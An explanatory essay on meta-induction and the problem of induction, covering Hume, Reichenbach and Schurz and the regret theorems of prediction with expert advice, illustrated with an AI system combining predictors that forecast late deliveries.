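# Meta-induction and how an AI should choose among its own predictors

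## The problem of choosing a prediction method by its record

Meta-induction is the practice of choosing among prediction methods, or combining their forecasts, according to how well each has done so far. Philosophers distinguish it from object-induction, which projects patterns in events. For example, expecting a late delivery on a rainy day because many past deliveries were late in the rain is object-induction, while trusting a weather-based forecast because it has usually been right is meta-induction. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has used meta-induction to propose an answer to the problem of induction, the question of what justifies reasoning from past to future. His proposal relies on theorems from prediction with expert advice, a branch of machine learning theory.

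An AI system might forecast each evening whether the next day's delivery to a shop will be late. It has three predictors, which are methods for forecasting the next event. The base-rate predictor reports the share of past deliveries that came late. The weather predictor uses rain and traffic. The contrarian predictor forecasts a reversal of the recent run, so its probability of a late delivery rises after a few punctual days. One evening, the three predictors put the probability of a late delivery at 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4, respectively. The weather predictor has been the most accurate over the past 200 days, and most people would let the system rely on it. The problem is to explain what justifies that reliance.

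### Hume's dilemma

The natural answer, that the weather predictor has the best record, relies on an inference from 200 observed days to an unobserved one. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can give a reason for such an inference. In *An Enquiry concerning the Human Understanding*, he divided the objects of human reason into relations of ideas, such as the truths of geometry, and matters of fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* sets out the dilemma that follows. A demonstrative argument establishes only what nobody can conceive to be false, but anyone can conceive that the course of nature changes. The weather predictor could start failing tomorrow without contradiction. An argument from experience, such as "good records have been a reliable guide before, so they will be a reliable guide now", assumes that the future will resemble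 the past, which is the claim that needs support.

Adding the missing assumption as a premise does not help. In *The Problem of Induction*, Salmon imagines an urn from which every black ball drawn so far has tasted of licorice. The conclusion that all the black balls taste of licorice goes beyond the evidence. Adding the premise that any two balls of the same colour have the same flavour makes the inference deductively valid, but then that premise needs a defence. "The predictor that has done best will go on doing best" is a premise of the same sort. Salmon points out that Hume's argument applies to every inference, however elaborate, whose conclusion goes beyond its premises, so a predictor with a detailed physical model of traffic is in the same position as one that merely counts.

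Some philosophers have accepted that this reasoning is circular but argued that the circularity is harmless. Max Black observed that an inductive argument for induction does not include its conclusion among its premises. It only uses the rule whose success it is meant to establish. Salmon replied by building the same argument for the opposite rule, counter-induction, which says that if most observed cases have gone one way, the next will go the other way. Counter-induction has a poor record, but under its own rule a poor record is a reason to expect success next time, so it supports itself exactly as induction does. If the delivery system's designers had told it to follow whichever predictor had the worst record, it would have done badly for 200 days, and a designer who reasoned counter-inductively would take those bad results as grounds for keeping the policy.

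According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Black's defenders say that a self-supporting argument works as a consistency check for people who already accept induction, and that nobody should expect it to persuade a sceptic. That is a fair answer, but counter-induction also passes this check, so nobody can use it to choose between the two rules.

However, counter-induction can sometimes win. Schurz (2021), in *The Impact of Meta-Induction*, describes a simple inductive rule that predicts whichever of two outcomes has been more frequent, choosing 1 in a tie or at the start. Suppose the sequence is 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The rule first predicts 1 and is wrong. The frequency of 1s is then zero, so it predicts 0 and is wrong again. The outcomes are now tied, so it predicts 1, but the next outcome is 0. The rule is wrong every time on this sequence, so a counter-inductive rule that predicts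 the opposite is always right. A more sophisticated inductive rule would detect the alternation, but it would fail on other sequences.

### Reichenbach's wager

Hume's own account was that people make such inferences out of custom or habit. Reichenbach (1938), in *The problem of induction*, agreed that induction is a habit but objected that this leaves open whether it is a good one. He accepted both halves of Hume's dilemma but rejected Hume's assumption that justifying an inference requires showing that its conclusion is true. Reichenbach held that showing this would be sufficient but isn't necessary. For example, a physician who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient, but knows that nothing else could, has sufficient reason to operate.

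This approach aims for optimality instead of reliability. A method is reliable if it succeeds above some stated level, and optimal if it does at least as well as any alternative. An optimal method can still do badly, because the alternatives may also do badly.

Reichenbach applied the idea to the aim of finding the limit of a relative frequency, which is the value that, for example, the share of late deliveries settles on as the number of deliveries grows. His method is now called the straight rule. If m of the n cases observed so far have had some feature, one supposes that the limit is m/n and corrects this figure with every new observation. Reichenbach called each such supposition a posit and compared it to a wager. If a limit p exists, then by definition the observed frequency must at some point come within any chosen distance of p and stay there, so anyone who keeps following the rule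 will eventually come that close to p. If no limit exists, no method can find one, so the straight rule succeeds if any method does. Shaffer (2019), in *Reichenbach, Russell and the Metaphysics of Induction*, gives the argument in its simplest form: nature is either uniform or not; if it is, scientific induction will succeed; if it is not, nothing will.

One of several gaps in this argument, which Reichenbach saw, is that countless other rules reach the same limit. For example, a rule could add 100/n to the observed frequency after n days, up to a maximum of 1. With 30 per cent of deliveries late, this rule gives 0.8 after 200 days and 0.31 after 10,000, and it converges as surely as the straight rule. Reichenbach answered that a correction of zero carries the smallest risk. Salmon thought the problem was more serious, and considered the argument's main defect to be that it justifies too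 many rules equally.

Another difficulty is that the guarantee concerns only the limit, and after any finite number of days the observed frequency may still be far from it. Reichenbach granted that convergence might come too late for human beings to notice, but replied that one should still take the chance, as a fisherman in unexplored waters does better to cast his net than to leave it in the boat. Marc Lange has objected that this assumes that one loses nothing by casting the net. A company that reroutes its vans on bad forecasts may lose more than one that makes no forecasts and allows extra time.

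Laurence BonJour, whom Shaffer quotes, makes the more basic complaint that the argument gives no reason to think any inductive conclusion is likely to be true. This is correct, and Reichenbach would have agreed. Whether it counts as an objection depends on what one wanted from a justification.

### The clairvoyant

Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, identifies a different flaw as the most destructive, namely the false claim that nothing can succeed when frequencies have no limit. Schurz gives a sequence that serves as a counterexample. Suppose one late delivery is followed by two punctual ones, then four late, eight punctual, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. The share of late deliveries swings forever between one third and roughly two thirds, yet anyone who knows the doubling pattern can forecast every delivery correctly. The objection dates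 from 1936 and does not depend on there being a pattern, because we cannot rule out in advance a clairvoyant who foresees each event of a series that looks completely disordered to everyone else.

Reichenbach's reply, from which the later literature grew, was that induction can be applied to the clairvoyant's own record. Suppose an inductivist records each of the clairvoyant's predictions as a hit or a miss. If the gift is genuine, the hits have a high limiting frequency, and for a perfect prophet that frequency is 1. The disorderly world therefore contains an orderly series, and the inductivist will find it. Reichenbach accepted that induction could recommend another method in this way, and wrote that the inductive principle "may lead to its own supersession".

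Recognising a successful forecaster does not by itself make the inductivist's own forecasts successful. The straight rule can identify the clairvoyant as good from her record of hits, but it still forecasts the next event poorly when applied to the events themselves. These are two levels of induction, and Reichenbach never showed how to combine them so that the inductivist's forecasts become as accurate as the clairvoyant's. His reply also assumes that the clairvoyant's success rate settles at a steady value. A clairvoyant who alternated between ever longer good and bad spells would have no such rate, but might still be worth consulting.

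The project was hopeless at the level of events anyway. Schurz cites the philosopher Hilary Putnam's result that, for any method that forecasts from past events alone, one can construct a sequence of events on which it always fails and another method always succeeds. If the only possible forecasts are "late" and "punctual", one can do this by computing the method's forecast at each step and making the opposite happen. But the result does not show that a forecaster who can also see and copy the successful method's forecasts must fail.

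Schurz's innovation was to ask for optimality only among accessible methods, meaning those whose past results and present forecasts one can see. This restriction gives up less than it may seem to, because a parcel company cannot use the forecasts of a clairvoyant who never shares them, and its system is not at fault for failing to match the clairvoyant's performance.

### The prediction game

To state the new aim exactly, Schurz and Sterkenburg both use a model called a prediction game. It has a sequence of events and a pool, which is the set of predictors under comparison. It also has an aggregator, the rule that selects a predictor from the pool or combines the pool's forecasts. Each round runs as follows:

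1. Every predictor in the pool issues its forecast of the next event.
2. The aggregator, which can see these forecasts and the record of each predictor, issues its own.
3. The event happens.
4. Every forecast receives a loss, a number for how far it was from what happened, and the records grow by one entry.

The model makes no assumption about where the events come from. They may follow a law, arise by chance, or come from an adversary who wants the aggregator to fail. Sterkenburg acknowledges that the model leaves out much of science, since scientists also develop theories and often receive their data all at once. But a system that forecasts one delivery a day fits the model closely.

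The penalty for a miss depends on the loss function. Let the event be 1 if the delivery is late and 0 if it is punctual, and suppose the weather predictor forecasts 0.8 and the delivery is late. Absolute loss is the distance between forecast and event, here 0.2. Squared loss is the square of that distance, 0.04. Logarithmic loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, about 0.22. Absolute and squared loss stay between 0 and 1 in this game, but logarithmic loss has no upper limit. A predictor that gave a late delivery probability zero would incur an infinite loss if the delivery were late.

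Convexity is one of two properties of loss functions that matter for the later argument. A loss function is convex if the loss of a weighted average of forecasts is never greater than the same weighted average of their losses. The three forecasts of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4 average 0.5. If the delivery is late, their squared losses average about 0.30, while the forecast of 0.5 has a squared loss of 0.25. All three loss functions above are convex, which is why an aggregator can limit its loss by averaging forecasts. It cannot do so if every forecast has to be either "late" or "punctual", because an average of the two is not allowed.

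A loss function is proper if forecasters minimise their own expected loss by reporting the probabilities they believe. Absolute loss is not proper. A forecaster who believes that a late delivery has probability 0.7 expects an absolute loss of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 from reporting 1, and so does better by exaggerating. Under squared loss, the same forecaster expects a loss of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting 1. Squared and logarithmic loss are both proper.

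With losses in hand one can say how far an aggregator has fallen short. Its regret is its own total loss minus that of the predictor with the lowest total loss so far. In symbols, if L<sub>n</sub> stands for total loss after n rounds,

regret after n rounds = L<sub>n</sub>(aggregator) − the smallest L<sub>n</sub>(P) among the predictors P in the pool.

The regret rate is the regret divided by n. The table shows the delivery system over four days, with an aggregator that averages the three forecasts. Absolute losses are in brackets.

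| Day | Delivery | Base-rate | Weather | Contrarian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | late | 0.3 (0.7) | 0.8 (0.2) | 0.4 (0.6) | 0.5 (0.5) |
| 2 | punctual | 0.3 (0.3) | 0.1 (0.1) | 0.2 (0.2) | 0.2 (0.2) |
| 3 | late | 0.3 (0.7) | 0.6 (0.4) | 0.9 (0.1) | 0.6 (0.4) |
| 4 | late | 0.3 (0.7) | 0.7 (0.3) | 0.2 (0.8) | 0.4 (0.6) |
| Total loss | | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The weather predictor has the lowest total, so the aggregator's regret is 0.7 and its regret rate is 0.175. Plain averaging does not use the record, and the regret rate would never fall if the same pattern continued. A meta-inductive aggregator would shift weight towards the weather predictor as its record improved.

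An aggregator is access-optimal if, in the long run, it is at least as successful as every predictor whose forecasts and record it can see, on every possible sequence of events. This means that any positive regret rate must shrink towards zero. Some aggregators provably achieve this for a finite pool and a convex loss that stays between 0 and 1. But access-optimality does not guarantee reliability. If all three delivery predictors were worthless, an access-optimal aggregator could be nearly as bad as the best of them.

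The company wants to know about tomorrow's delivery, and after 200 days the weather predictor has the best record. Philosophers and learning theorists who accept the same mathematics disagree about what such a record justifies. It might justify a policy of giving more weight to whichever predictors have done best, because that policy cannot fall far behind the best predictor in the long run. It might also justify the belief that the weather predictor will be right tomorrow, which is a much stronger claim and the one Hume attacked. Or it might justify neither without a further assumption about how deliveries behave, or a judgement about which predictors deserved a place in the pool.

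## What the regret theorems prove

An access-optimal aggregator must do as well in the long run as its best predictor on every sequence of events. An aggregator can meet this standard by spreading its weight over several predictors, but not by always copying whichever one has done best so far. The theorems show how fast the regret rate falls for aggregators that spread their weight, and how much regret no aggregator can avoid.

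Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, give most of the results that follow. They trace the subject to work on repeated games by James Hannan and David Blackwell, and credit its modern form to Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth and to Vladimir Vovk.

### Why copying the leader fails

Suppose the pool has two predictors, one that always forecasts 0 and one that always forecasts 1. Imitate-the-best, the aggregator that copies the predictor with the best record, then predicts whichever outcome has been more frequent so far. If it copies the constant 1 when the two are tied, it is the same as the simple inductive rule that was wrong every time on the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, .... After 1,000 rounds of that sequence, imitate-the-best has a loss of 1,000 and each constant predictor has a loss of 500. Its regret rate never falls below 0.5.

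The failure does not depend on the tie rule. Suppose the constant 1 forecasts 0.5 in the first round only, and the events alternate, starting with 0. The constant 0 leads by half a point after the first round, and the lead then changes every round without any ties. Imitate-the-best is therefore wrong in every round after the first.

The failure depends on large, frequent changes in the leader's forecasts. Sterkenburg notes that imitate-the-best does well when the lead rarely changes hands. It can also do well when the lead changes constantly, as long as each new leader forecasts nearly the same as the old one. Suppose the pool contains every constant forecast between 0 and 1, and the loss is squared error. The constant with the best record is then the observed frequency of 1s, so imitate-the-best becomes Reichenbach's straight rule. On the alternating sequence, its forecast soon settles near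 0.5. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that its regret after n rounds is at most 8(1 + ln n) on any sequence, even though the pool is infinite.

Giving every predictor some weight is not enough to fix the problem. Schurz (2024) points out in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* that weighting predictors by their success rates is also not optimal. Suppose 70 per cent of events are 1s and the pool again has the constants 0 and 1. Their success rates settle at 0.3 and 0.7, so the aggregator forecasts 0.7. Its average absolute loss is 0.42, while the constant 1 averages 0.30. The gap of 0.12 never closes because the constant 0 keeps 30 per cent of the weight.

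### Exponential weighting

Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm reduces the weight of bad predictors much faster. In its simplest form, every predictor forecasts 0 or 1 and starts with weight 1, and the aggregator chooses the forecast with more total weight behind it. Each mistake multiplies a predictor's weight by a constant below 1, here one half. Whenever the aggregator errs, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong forecast, so the total falls by at least a quarter. But the total is always at least the weight of the best predictor, which halves only when that predictor errs. With ten predictors, the aggregator therefore makes at most about 2.4 times as many mistakes as the best predictor, plus 8.

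For forecasts between 0 and 1, the same idea gives exponential weighting. After each round, a predictor's weight is exp(−η × its total loss), where the learning rate η is positive. The aggregator forecasts the weighted average of the predictors' forecasts. A higher η shifts weight faster towards the predictor with the lowest total loss so far.

The proof that this works tracks the sum of the weights. The sum must shrink quickly if the aggregator does badly, but a good predictor in the pool limits how far it can shrink. Suppose there are N predictors and n rounds, and the loss is convex and between 0 and 1. Let L* be the best predictor's total loss and L(A) the aggregator's.

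1. Let W<sub>t</sub> be the sum of the weights after t rounds. Every weight starts at 1, so W<sub>0</sub> = N.
2. The final sum is at least as large as the best predictor's weight, exp(−ηL*). Therefore ln(W<sub>n</sub>/N) ≥ −ηL* − ln N.
3. In each round, every weight shrinks by the factor exp(−η × that predictor's loss). The ratio W<sub>t</sub>/W<sub>t−1</sub> is the weighted average of these factors. By an inequality of Wassily Hoeffding's, the logarithm of this average is at most −η × (the weighted average loss) + η²/8.
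4. Because the loss is convex, the aggregator's loss is no greater than the weighted average loss. So ln(W<sub>t</sub>/W<sub>t−1</sub>) ≤ −η × (the aggregator's loss) + η²/8.
5. Adding this up over all rounds gives ln(W<sub>n</sub>/N) ≤ −ηL(A) + nη²/8.
6. Steps 2 and 5 together give −ηL* − ln N ≤ −ηL(A) + nη²/8. Rearranging and dividing by η,

regret = L(A) − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηn/8.

No step assumes anything about where the events come from.

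For example, suppose three predictors always put the probability of a late delivery at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 respectively, and the next four deliveries are late, late, on time and late. The loss is absolute and η is 1.

| Day | Delivery | Shares of weight (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) | Aggregator's forecast | Aggregator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | late | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.533 | 0.467 |
| 2 | late | 0.46, 0.31, 0.23 | 0.616 | 0.384 |
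| 3 | punctual | 0.59, 0.26, 0.15 | 0.692 | 0.692 |
| 4 | late | 0.46, 0.31, 0.23 | 0.616 | 0.384 |

The aggregator loses 1.93 in total, and the best predictor, the constant 0.9, loses 1.2. The regret is therefore 0.73, which is below the bound of ln 3 + 4/8, or 1.60. The proof places ln(W<sub>4</sub>/3) between −2.30 (step 2) and −1.43 (step 5), and the actual value is −1.77.

### Tuning the learning rate

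The two terms of the bound pull in opposite directions. A low η makes (ln N)/η large, because the aggregator takes a long time to abandon bad predictors. A high η makes ηn/8 large, because the aggregator overreacts to recent luck. If n is known in advance, the best choice is η = √(8 ln N/n), and the bound becomes

regret ≤ √(n ln N/2).

With ten predictors and 1,000 rounds, the best η is about 0.136 and the regret is at most 33.9, or 0.034 per round. With η = 1, the bound would be 127.

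A delivery company doesn't know how many days its system will run. One solution is the doubling trick, in which the aggregator restarts at rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, each time with the η suited to the coming block. This makes the bound about 3.4 times as large. Lowering η gradually, using √(8 ln N/t) in round t, gives a smaller bound. The regret after any number of rounds n is then at most 2√(n ln N/2) + √(ln N/8), roughly twice the bound for a known n.

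Schurz uses a version with a falling η, which guarantees a regret rate of at most 1.77√(ln N/n). For ten predictors and 1,000 rounds, this is 0.085. The 1.77 comes from rounding up a small term to simplify the formula. Without that rounding, the bound is 0.068.

Schurz first built his argument on a different aggregator, in his 2008 paper *The Meta-inductivist's Winning Strategy in the Prediction Game*. This aggregator weights each predictor by how much less that predictor has lost than the aggregator has. The difference is the aggregator's regret relative to the predictor, and Schurz calls it the predictor's attractivity. As Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz (2018) state the rule, predictors that have done worse than the aggregator get no weight, and if none has done better, all get equal weight.

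These regret weights have their own short proof, which uses the sum of the aggregator's squared regrets relative to each predictor, with negative regrets set to zero. In each round this sum grows by at most a cross term plus the squares of that round's changes in regret. The cross term is twice the sum of each old positive regret times its change, and it is zero or less because the weights are proportional to the old positive regrets and the loss is convex. Each squared change is at most 1. The sum therefore grows by at most N per round and is at most nN after n rounds, so no single regret exceeds √(nN), and the regret rate is at most √(N/n).

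Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi derived this bound from a more general theorem in their textbook, but they withdrew that proof in their errata because it assumed a smoothness that fails when a regret is exactly zero. Their corrected general formula gives a bound that is larger by a factor of √2 in this case. The direct argument above avoids the problem and keeps the original bound.

| Aggregator | Bound on regret rate | N = 10, n = 1,000 | N = 1,000, n = 1,000 |
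|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weighting, n known | √(ln N/2n) | 0.034 | 0.059 |
| Exponential weighting, n unknown (Schurz) | 1.77√(ln N/n) | 0.085 | 0.147 |
| Regret weights (Schurz, 2008) | √(N/n) | 0.1 | 1 |

The difference matters little for a small pool. With 1,000 predictors, the bound for regret weights is still uninformative after 1,000 rounds, since no loss rate can exceed 1. The bound for exponential weighting grows only with the logarithm of N, so even a very large pool increases it little.

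Schurz says that regret quickly becomes negligible once there are more rounds than predictors. This is somewhat optimistic as a worst-case claim. For the delivery system, with three predictors and 200 days, his formula allows a regret rate as high as 0.13, which could easily exceed the difference between a good predictor and a mediocre one.

The guarantee is stronger when the best predictor's total loss, L*, is small. With η tuned to L*, the regret is at most √(2L* ln N) + ln N. If the best of ten predictors loses only 20 over 1,000 rounds, the bound is 11.9 instead of 33.9. If L* isn't known in advance, the aggregator can adjust η as it goes and get a bound of the same form, with the leading term doubled.

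### The Bayesian mixture

Under logarithmic loss, the regret need not grow with n. Logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so the proof above does not cover it, but a simpler one does.

Each predictor gives every event a probability. Multiplying the probabilities it gave to the events that happened yields its probability for the whole sequence, P(sequence). Since logarithms turn products into sums, the predictor's total logarithmic loss is −ln P(sequence). Now give each predictor P a starting weight w(P), with the weights adding up to 1. The Bayesian mixture is the aggregator whose probability for any sequence is the weighted average

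M(sequence) = Σ w(P) × P(sequence).

A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so M(sequence) ≥ w(P) × P(sequence) for every P. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

total loss of M ≤ total loss of P − ln w(P).

With equal starting weights, the regret never exceeds ln N. For ten predictors this bound is about 2.3, so after 1,000 rounds the regret rate is at most about 0.0023.

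The constants 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 assign probabilities of 0.0729, 0.0625 and 0.0064 to the sequence of four deliveries above, and the mixture assigns it 0.0473. The total loss is 3.05 for the mixture and 2.62 for the constant 0.9, so the regret is 0.43, below the bound of ln 3, or about 1.10.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also describe the mixture in terms of betting. A gambler divides her money equally among ten tipsters' systems and never moves money between them. Whatever the odds were, she ends with at least a tenth of what she would have had if she had put everything on the best system. Logarithmic loss measures wealth on a logarithmic scale, so her regret is at most ln 10.

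Bayes's rule multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability that predictor gave to what happened. Under logarithmic loss, this is exponential weighting with η = 1. But the bound holds on each sequence separately, and it does not require that any predictor be true or that the starting weights express anyone's beliefs. The starting weights only limit the mixture's regret relative to each predictor. If a predictor starts with a weight of one in a thousand, the mixture's regret relative to it is at most 6.9. The pool can even be infinite, as long as the starting weights add up to 1.

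### Which losses allow the faster rate

Vovk found the general condition for a regret that stays below a fixed number, and it has the name mixability. In each round, the aggregator of the Bayesian proof loses exactly the amount by which the logarithm of the total weight falls. For another loss function, one can ask whether there is always a forecast that loses no more than the corresponding amount. The loss is mixable with learning rate η if, for any forecasts f<sub>i</sub> and any weights w<sub>i</sub> adding up to 1, some single forecast p satisfies

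loss(p, y) ≤ −(1/η) ln Σ w<sub>i</sub> exp(−η × loss(f<sub>i</sub>, y))

for every possible event y. The aggregator must choose p before it knows y, so the same p has to work for all of them. If it always can, adding up the rounds gives a regret of at most (ln N)/η. The term ηn/8 disappears.

Suppose two predictors have equal weight, and one forecasts 0 while the other forecasts 1. With η = 2, the right-hand side is 0.283 whichever event happens. Under squared loss, the forecast 0.5 loses 0.25 either way, which is below 0.283. Under absolute loss, it loses 0.5 either way, and any other forecast loses more than 0.5 on one of the two events. The right-hand side is below 0.5 for every positive η, so absolute loss is not mixable. Under absolute loss, the average of the two forecasts loses exactly the average of their losses, so hedging between them brings no benefit. Because squared loss is curved,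 the average forecast loses less than the average of their losses, and this gain offsets the loss from having to learn which predictor is best.

For the same reason, an aggregator can beat every predictor in its pool under squared loss. On the alternating sequence, with two predictors that always forecast 0 and 1 respectively and a learning rate of η = 0.5, exponential weighting averages a loss of about 0.32, while each predictor averages 0.5. With yes-or-no events and absolute loss, exponential weighting never does better than the best predictor.

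An aggregator can sometimes get a lower regret bound by combining forecasts in a way other than averaging. Under squared loss, averaging N predictors with exponential weights has regret of at most 2 ln N. Vovk's aggregating algorithm instead computes a forecast that meets the mixability condition with η = 2, which lowers the bound to ½ ln N. For ten predictors, the bound falls from 4.6 to 1.2.

Vovk and Zhdanov (2018), in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, extended the result to events with more than two outcomes. Their Brier loss adds up the squared errors over all outcomes. They proved that the regret is at most ln N and that no aggregator can guarantee a smaller bound. They then tested the algorithm on probabilities calculated from bookmakers' odds. The theorem limited the total regret to 2.08 over 6,473 English football matches with eight bookmakers, and to 1.39 over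 10,087 tennis matches with four. The algorithm stayed close to the best bookmaker throughout, even though the best bookmaker kept changing and some did poorly.

When a company scores its predictors by squared or logarithmic loss, the total extra loss from not knowing which one is best has a fixed limit. With absolute loss, the worst-case extra loss keeps growing, though by less each day.

### The regret nobody can avoid

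Under absolute loss, regret can grow for any forecasting method, not just exponential weighting. Suppose the events are flips of a fair coin. A forecast of p loses p if the event is 0 and 1 − p if it is 1, so every forecaster's expected loss per flip is ½p + ½(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever method it uses.

Regret here is the forecaster's total loss minus that of the better constant, 0 or 1, chosen after the flips. Over four flips, the better constant makes no mistakes if all four agree, which happens in 2 of the 16 possible sequences. It makes one mistake in 8 of them and two in the other 6. Its expected total loss is (0 × 2 + 1 × 8 + 2 × 6)/16 = 1.25, or 0.3125 per flip. The forecaster's expected total is 2, so its expected regret is 0.75. Since this is an average over the 16 sequences, at least one of them gives a regret of 0.75 or more.

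With two constant predictors, the expected regret after n coin flips is about √(n/2π) when n is large, or 12.6 after 1,000 flips. Thomas Cover showed that, for large n, this is also the lowest worst-case regret any forecaster can achieve against these two predictors. With N predictors that each guess at random, the luckiest one gets further ahead, and the expected regret approaches √(n ln N/2) as n and N grow. This matches the bound for exponential weighting, including the constant, so no other aggregator can have a better general guarantee for convex losses between 0 and 1, except for small pools or short runs.

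In this example, the aggregator has regret even though it made no mistake. The winning constant contained no more information about the coin than the losing one, and it can be identified only in hindsight. To match it every time, an aggregator would have to predict random outcomes.

Some regret is unavoidable under mixable losses too, as logarithmic loss shows. Suppose eight predictors are each certain of a different one of the eight possible sequences of outcomes for three deliveries. The aggregator's probabilities for the eight sequences add up to 1, so at least one sequence gets a probability of 1/8 or less. If that sequence occurs, the aggregator loses at least ln 8 more than the predictor that was certain of it, which loses nothing.

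Coin flips also limit the guarantees an aggregator can have about recent performance. A company might care more about last week than last year, and count each day's loss 1 per cent less for every day that has passed since. All past days together then never weigh more than 100 full days, which is too few for luck to average out completely. On coin flips, with the constants 0 and 1 as predictors, the average discounted regret stays near 0.03 however long the system runs. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that the average discounted regret can be brought to zero in the long run only if old losses fade so slowly that their total weight grows without limit.

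### Yes-or-no forecasts

An aggregator that has to say "late" or "punctual" cannot average its predictors' forecasts, so an adversary can use Putnam's construction to make it wrong every day by always choosing the opposite outcome. Either the predictor that always says "late" or the one that always says "punctual" is right at least half the time, so the aggregator's regret after n days is at least n/2. This limit also applies to weighted majority, whose guarantee allows about twice as many mistakes as the best predictor makes, even with the smallest penalties.

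The standard solution is to randomise. The aggregator computes exponential weights as before, then draws one predictor at random, with probability equal to its share of the weight, and copies its forecast. The expected loss is the weighted average of the predictors' losses, so the proof works without convexity and the expected regret is at most √(n ln N/2). The actual regret also depends on which predictors are drawn. With probability at least 1 − δ, it exceeds this bound by no more than √(n ln(1/δ)/2). For ten predictors, 1,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, the combined bound is 72.6, or 0.073 per round.

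Randomising also makes imitate-the-best work against an adversary. Hannan's method adds a random number to each predictor's total loss before choosing the lowest, so the adversary cannot know which predictor will be chosen. If the random numbers come from a suitable distribution, the expected regret is again of the order of √(n ln N).

These results assume that the event does not depend on which predictor the aggregator has just drawn. The adversary may know the rule, the weights and every earlier draw, but must fix the event without seeing the current one. This assumption is reasonable for tomorrow's weather, but less reasonable if drivers see the forecast "late" before they set out, because the forecast may change what they do. Forecasts that change the outcome need separate treatment.

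Schurz objects to randomising because he wants a guarantee that doesn't depend on this assumption. He proposes a group of meta-inductivists who each make a yes-or-no forecast, in proportions that approximate the weights. If the weighted average is 0.62, six members of a group of ten would forecast "late". Sterkenburg considers this an imperfect substitute for a single forecaster who can state a probability, partly because of the rounding. The group's average success is near-optimal, but a company that has to act on one member's forecast doesn't get that guarantee. The problem doesn't arise for a system that can report a probability, as the delivery system can.

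### Exact optimal play

The bound for exponential weighting is the best possible in the limit of many predictors and many rounds, but it doesn't settle which strategy is optimal for a given number of predictors. Mathematicians treat this question as a game in which an adversary decides which predictors gain in each round and the aggregator chooses the probability of following each one. The aggregator tries to minimise its regret, which the adversary tries to maximise.

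Gravin, Peres and Sivan proved that the adversary's best strategy against three predictors, in a game of random length, is one they called COMB. The adversary ranks the predictors by their records and tosses a coin to decide whether the odd or the even ranks gain. They conjectured that COMB is asymptotically optimal for any number of predictors. It is optimal for up to four, but for five the best strategy sets the first and third ranks against the other three. Calder and Drenska (2026), in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*, proved that with six or more predictors no fixed division by rank is optimal throughout the game. The adversary has to vary its choice with the sizes of the gaps between the predictors' records. They also formalised the main results in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

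This makes a simple formula for perfect play in large pools less likely, but it also supports using exponential weighting. Calder and Drenska showed that when one predictor is far ahead, the optimal probability of following any other shrinks exponentially with the lead. For games of random length, they proved an upper bound on regret about 11 per cent lower than the one from exponential weighting, and showed that it is exact in the limit of many predictors. A better aggregator would therefore gain little in the worst case.

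### Small regret with large losses

None of these bounds implies that the best predictor is accurate. If the best of ten predictors has an absolute loss rate of 0.48 over 1,000 rounds, tuned exponential weighting is only guaranteed to keep its loss rate below 0.514. Always predicting 0.5 would give a loss rate of exactly 0.5 on yes-or-no events.

An aggregator can also do badly for much of a run and still end with a small regret. Suppose one of two predictors is right on each of the first 500 days and wrong on each of the next 500, while the other does the reverse. An aggregator with exponential weights tuned to 1,000 days loses only about 10 in the first half, because it soon relies on the first predictor. It loses about 491 in the second half, because it keeps relying on that predictor for most of it. Its total loss is 500.5 and each predictor's is 500, so its regret is 0.5, far below the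 bound of 18.6. An aggregator that switched predictors halfway would have lost almost nothing, but regret compares the aggregator only with the predictors in the pool, and none of them made that switch.

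## The view that past success justifies the choice without assumptions

Schurz argues that the regret theorems justify choosing among predictors by their past success, with no assumption about how events will behave. He first made the case in *The Meta-inductivist's Winning Strategy in the Prediction Game* and developed it in his 2019 book *Hume's Problem Solved*. His argument starts with a mathematical proof that one form of meta-induction is access-optimal on every sequence of events. This step is a priori, meaning that it does not depend on experience. He then adds the empirical claim that object-inductive methods, which project patterns in events, have so far predicted better than their rivals, so meta-induction gives them most of the weight.

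Schurz accepts that Hume ruled out any a priori proof that induction is reliable. Schurz (2023) writes in *In Search for Optimal Methods* that an optimal method may be only the "best of a bad lot".

### Deceptive predictors

The mathematical step makes no assumption about the predictors either. The pool may even contain a predictor that fails exactly when the aggregator relies on it. Schurz's example is a stock market bubble, in which a forecast that a share will rise leads so many investors to buy it that its price later crashes.

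*The Impact of Meta-Induction* describes a simulation with four such deceivers. Each was wrong whenever the aggregator copied it and right otherwise. The aggregator used a cautious version of imitate-the-best, which switched predictors only when another led by a set margin. It got the first event right and every later one wrong, while the deceivers were right three quarters of the time on average.

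An aggregator that spreads its weight does much better. If the four deceivers have equal weight and three of them correctly forecast 1, the weighted average is 0.75 and its absolute loss is 0.25, the same as the deceivers' average loss. A predictor that errs whenever its weight is high soon loses that weight. The regret bound for exponential weighting holds no matter how the predictors behave.

He also reports that in realistic tests the average regret rate was about 5 per cent of the worst-case bound. He calculates this as 0.00011 for ten predictors and 1,000 rounds, but he leaves out a square root. The correct figure is about 0.004, which is still small.

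### Why the argument is not circular

The older argument that Salmon attacked used induction to support induction. Schurz's argument relies on observation for the premise that object-inductive methods have the better record, but it derives the rationality of following good records from a proof that does not rely on any method's record. The proof can be demonstrative in Hume's sense because its conclusion only compares the aggregator with the methods in its pool, and this comparison holds whether or not nature changes.

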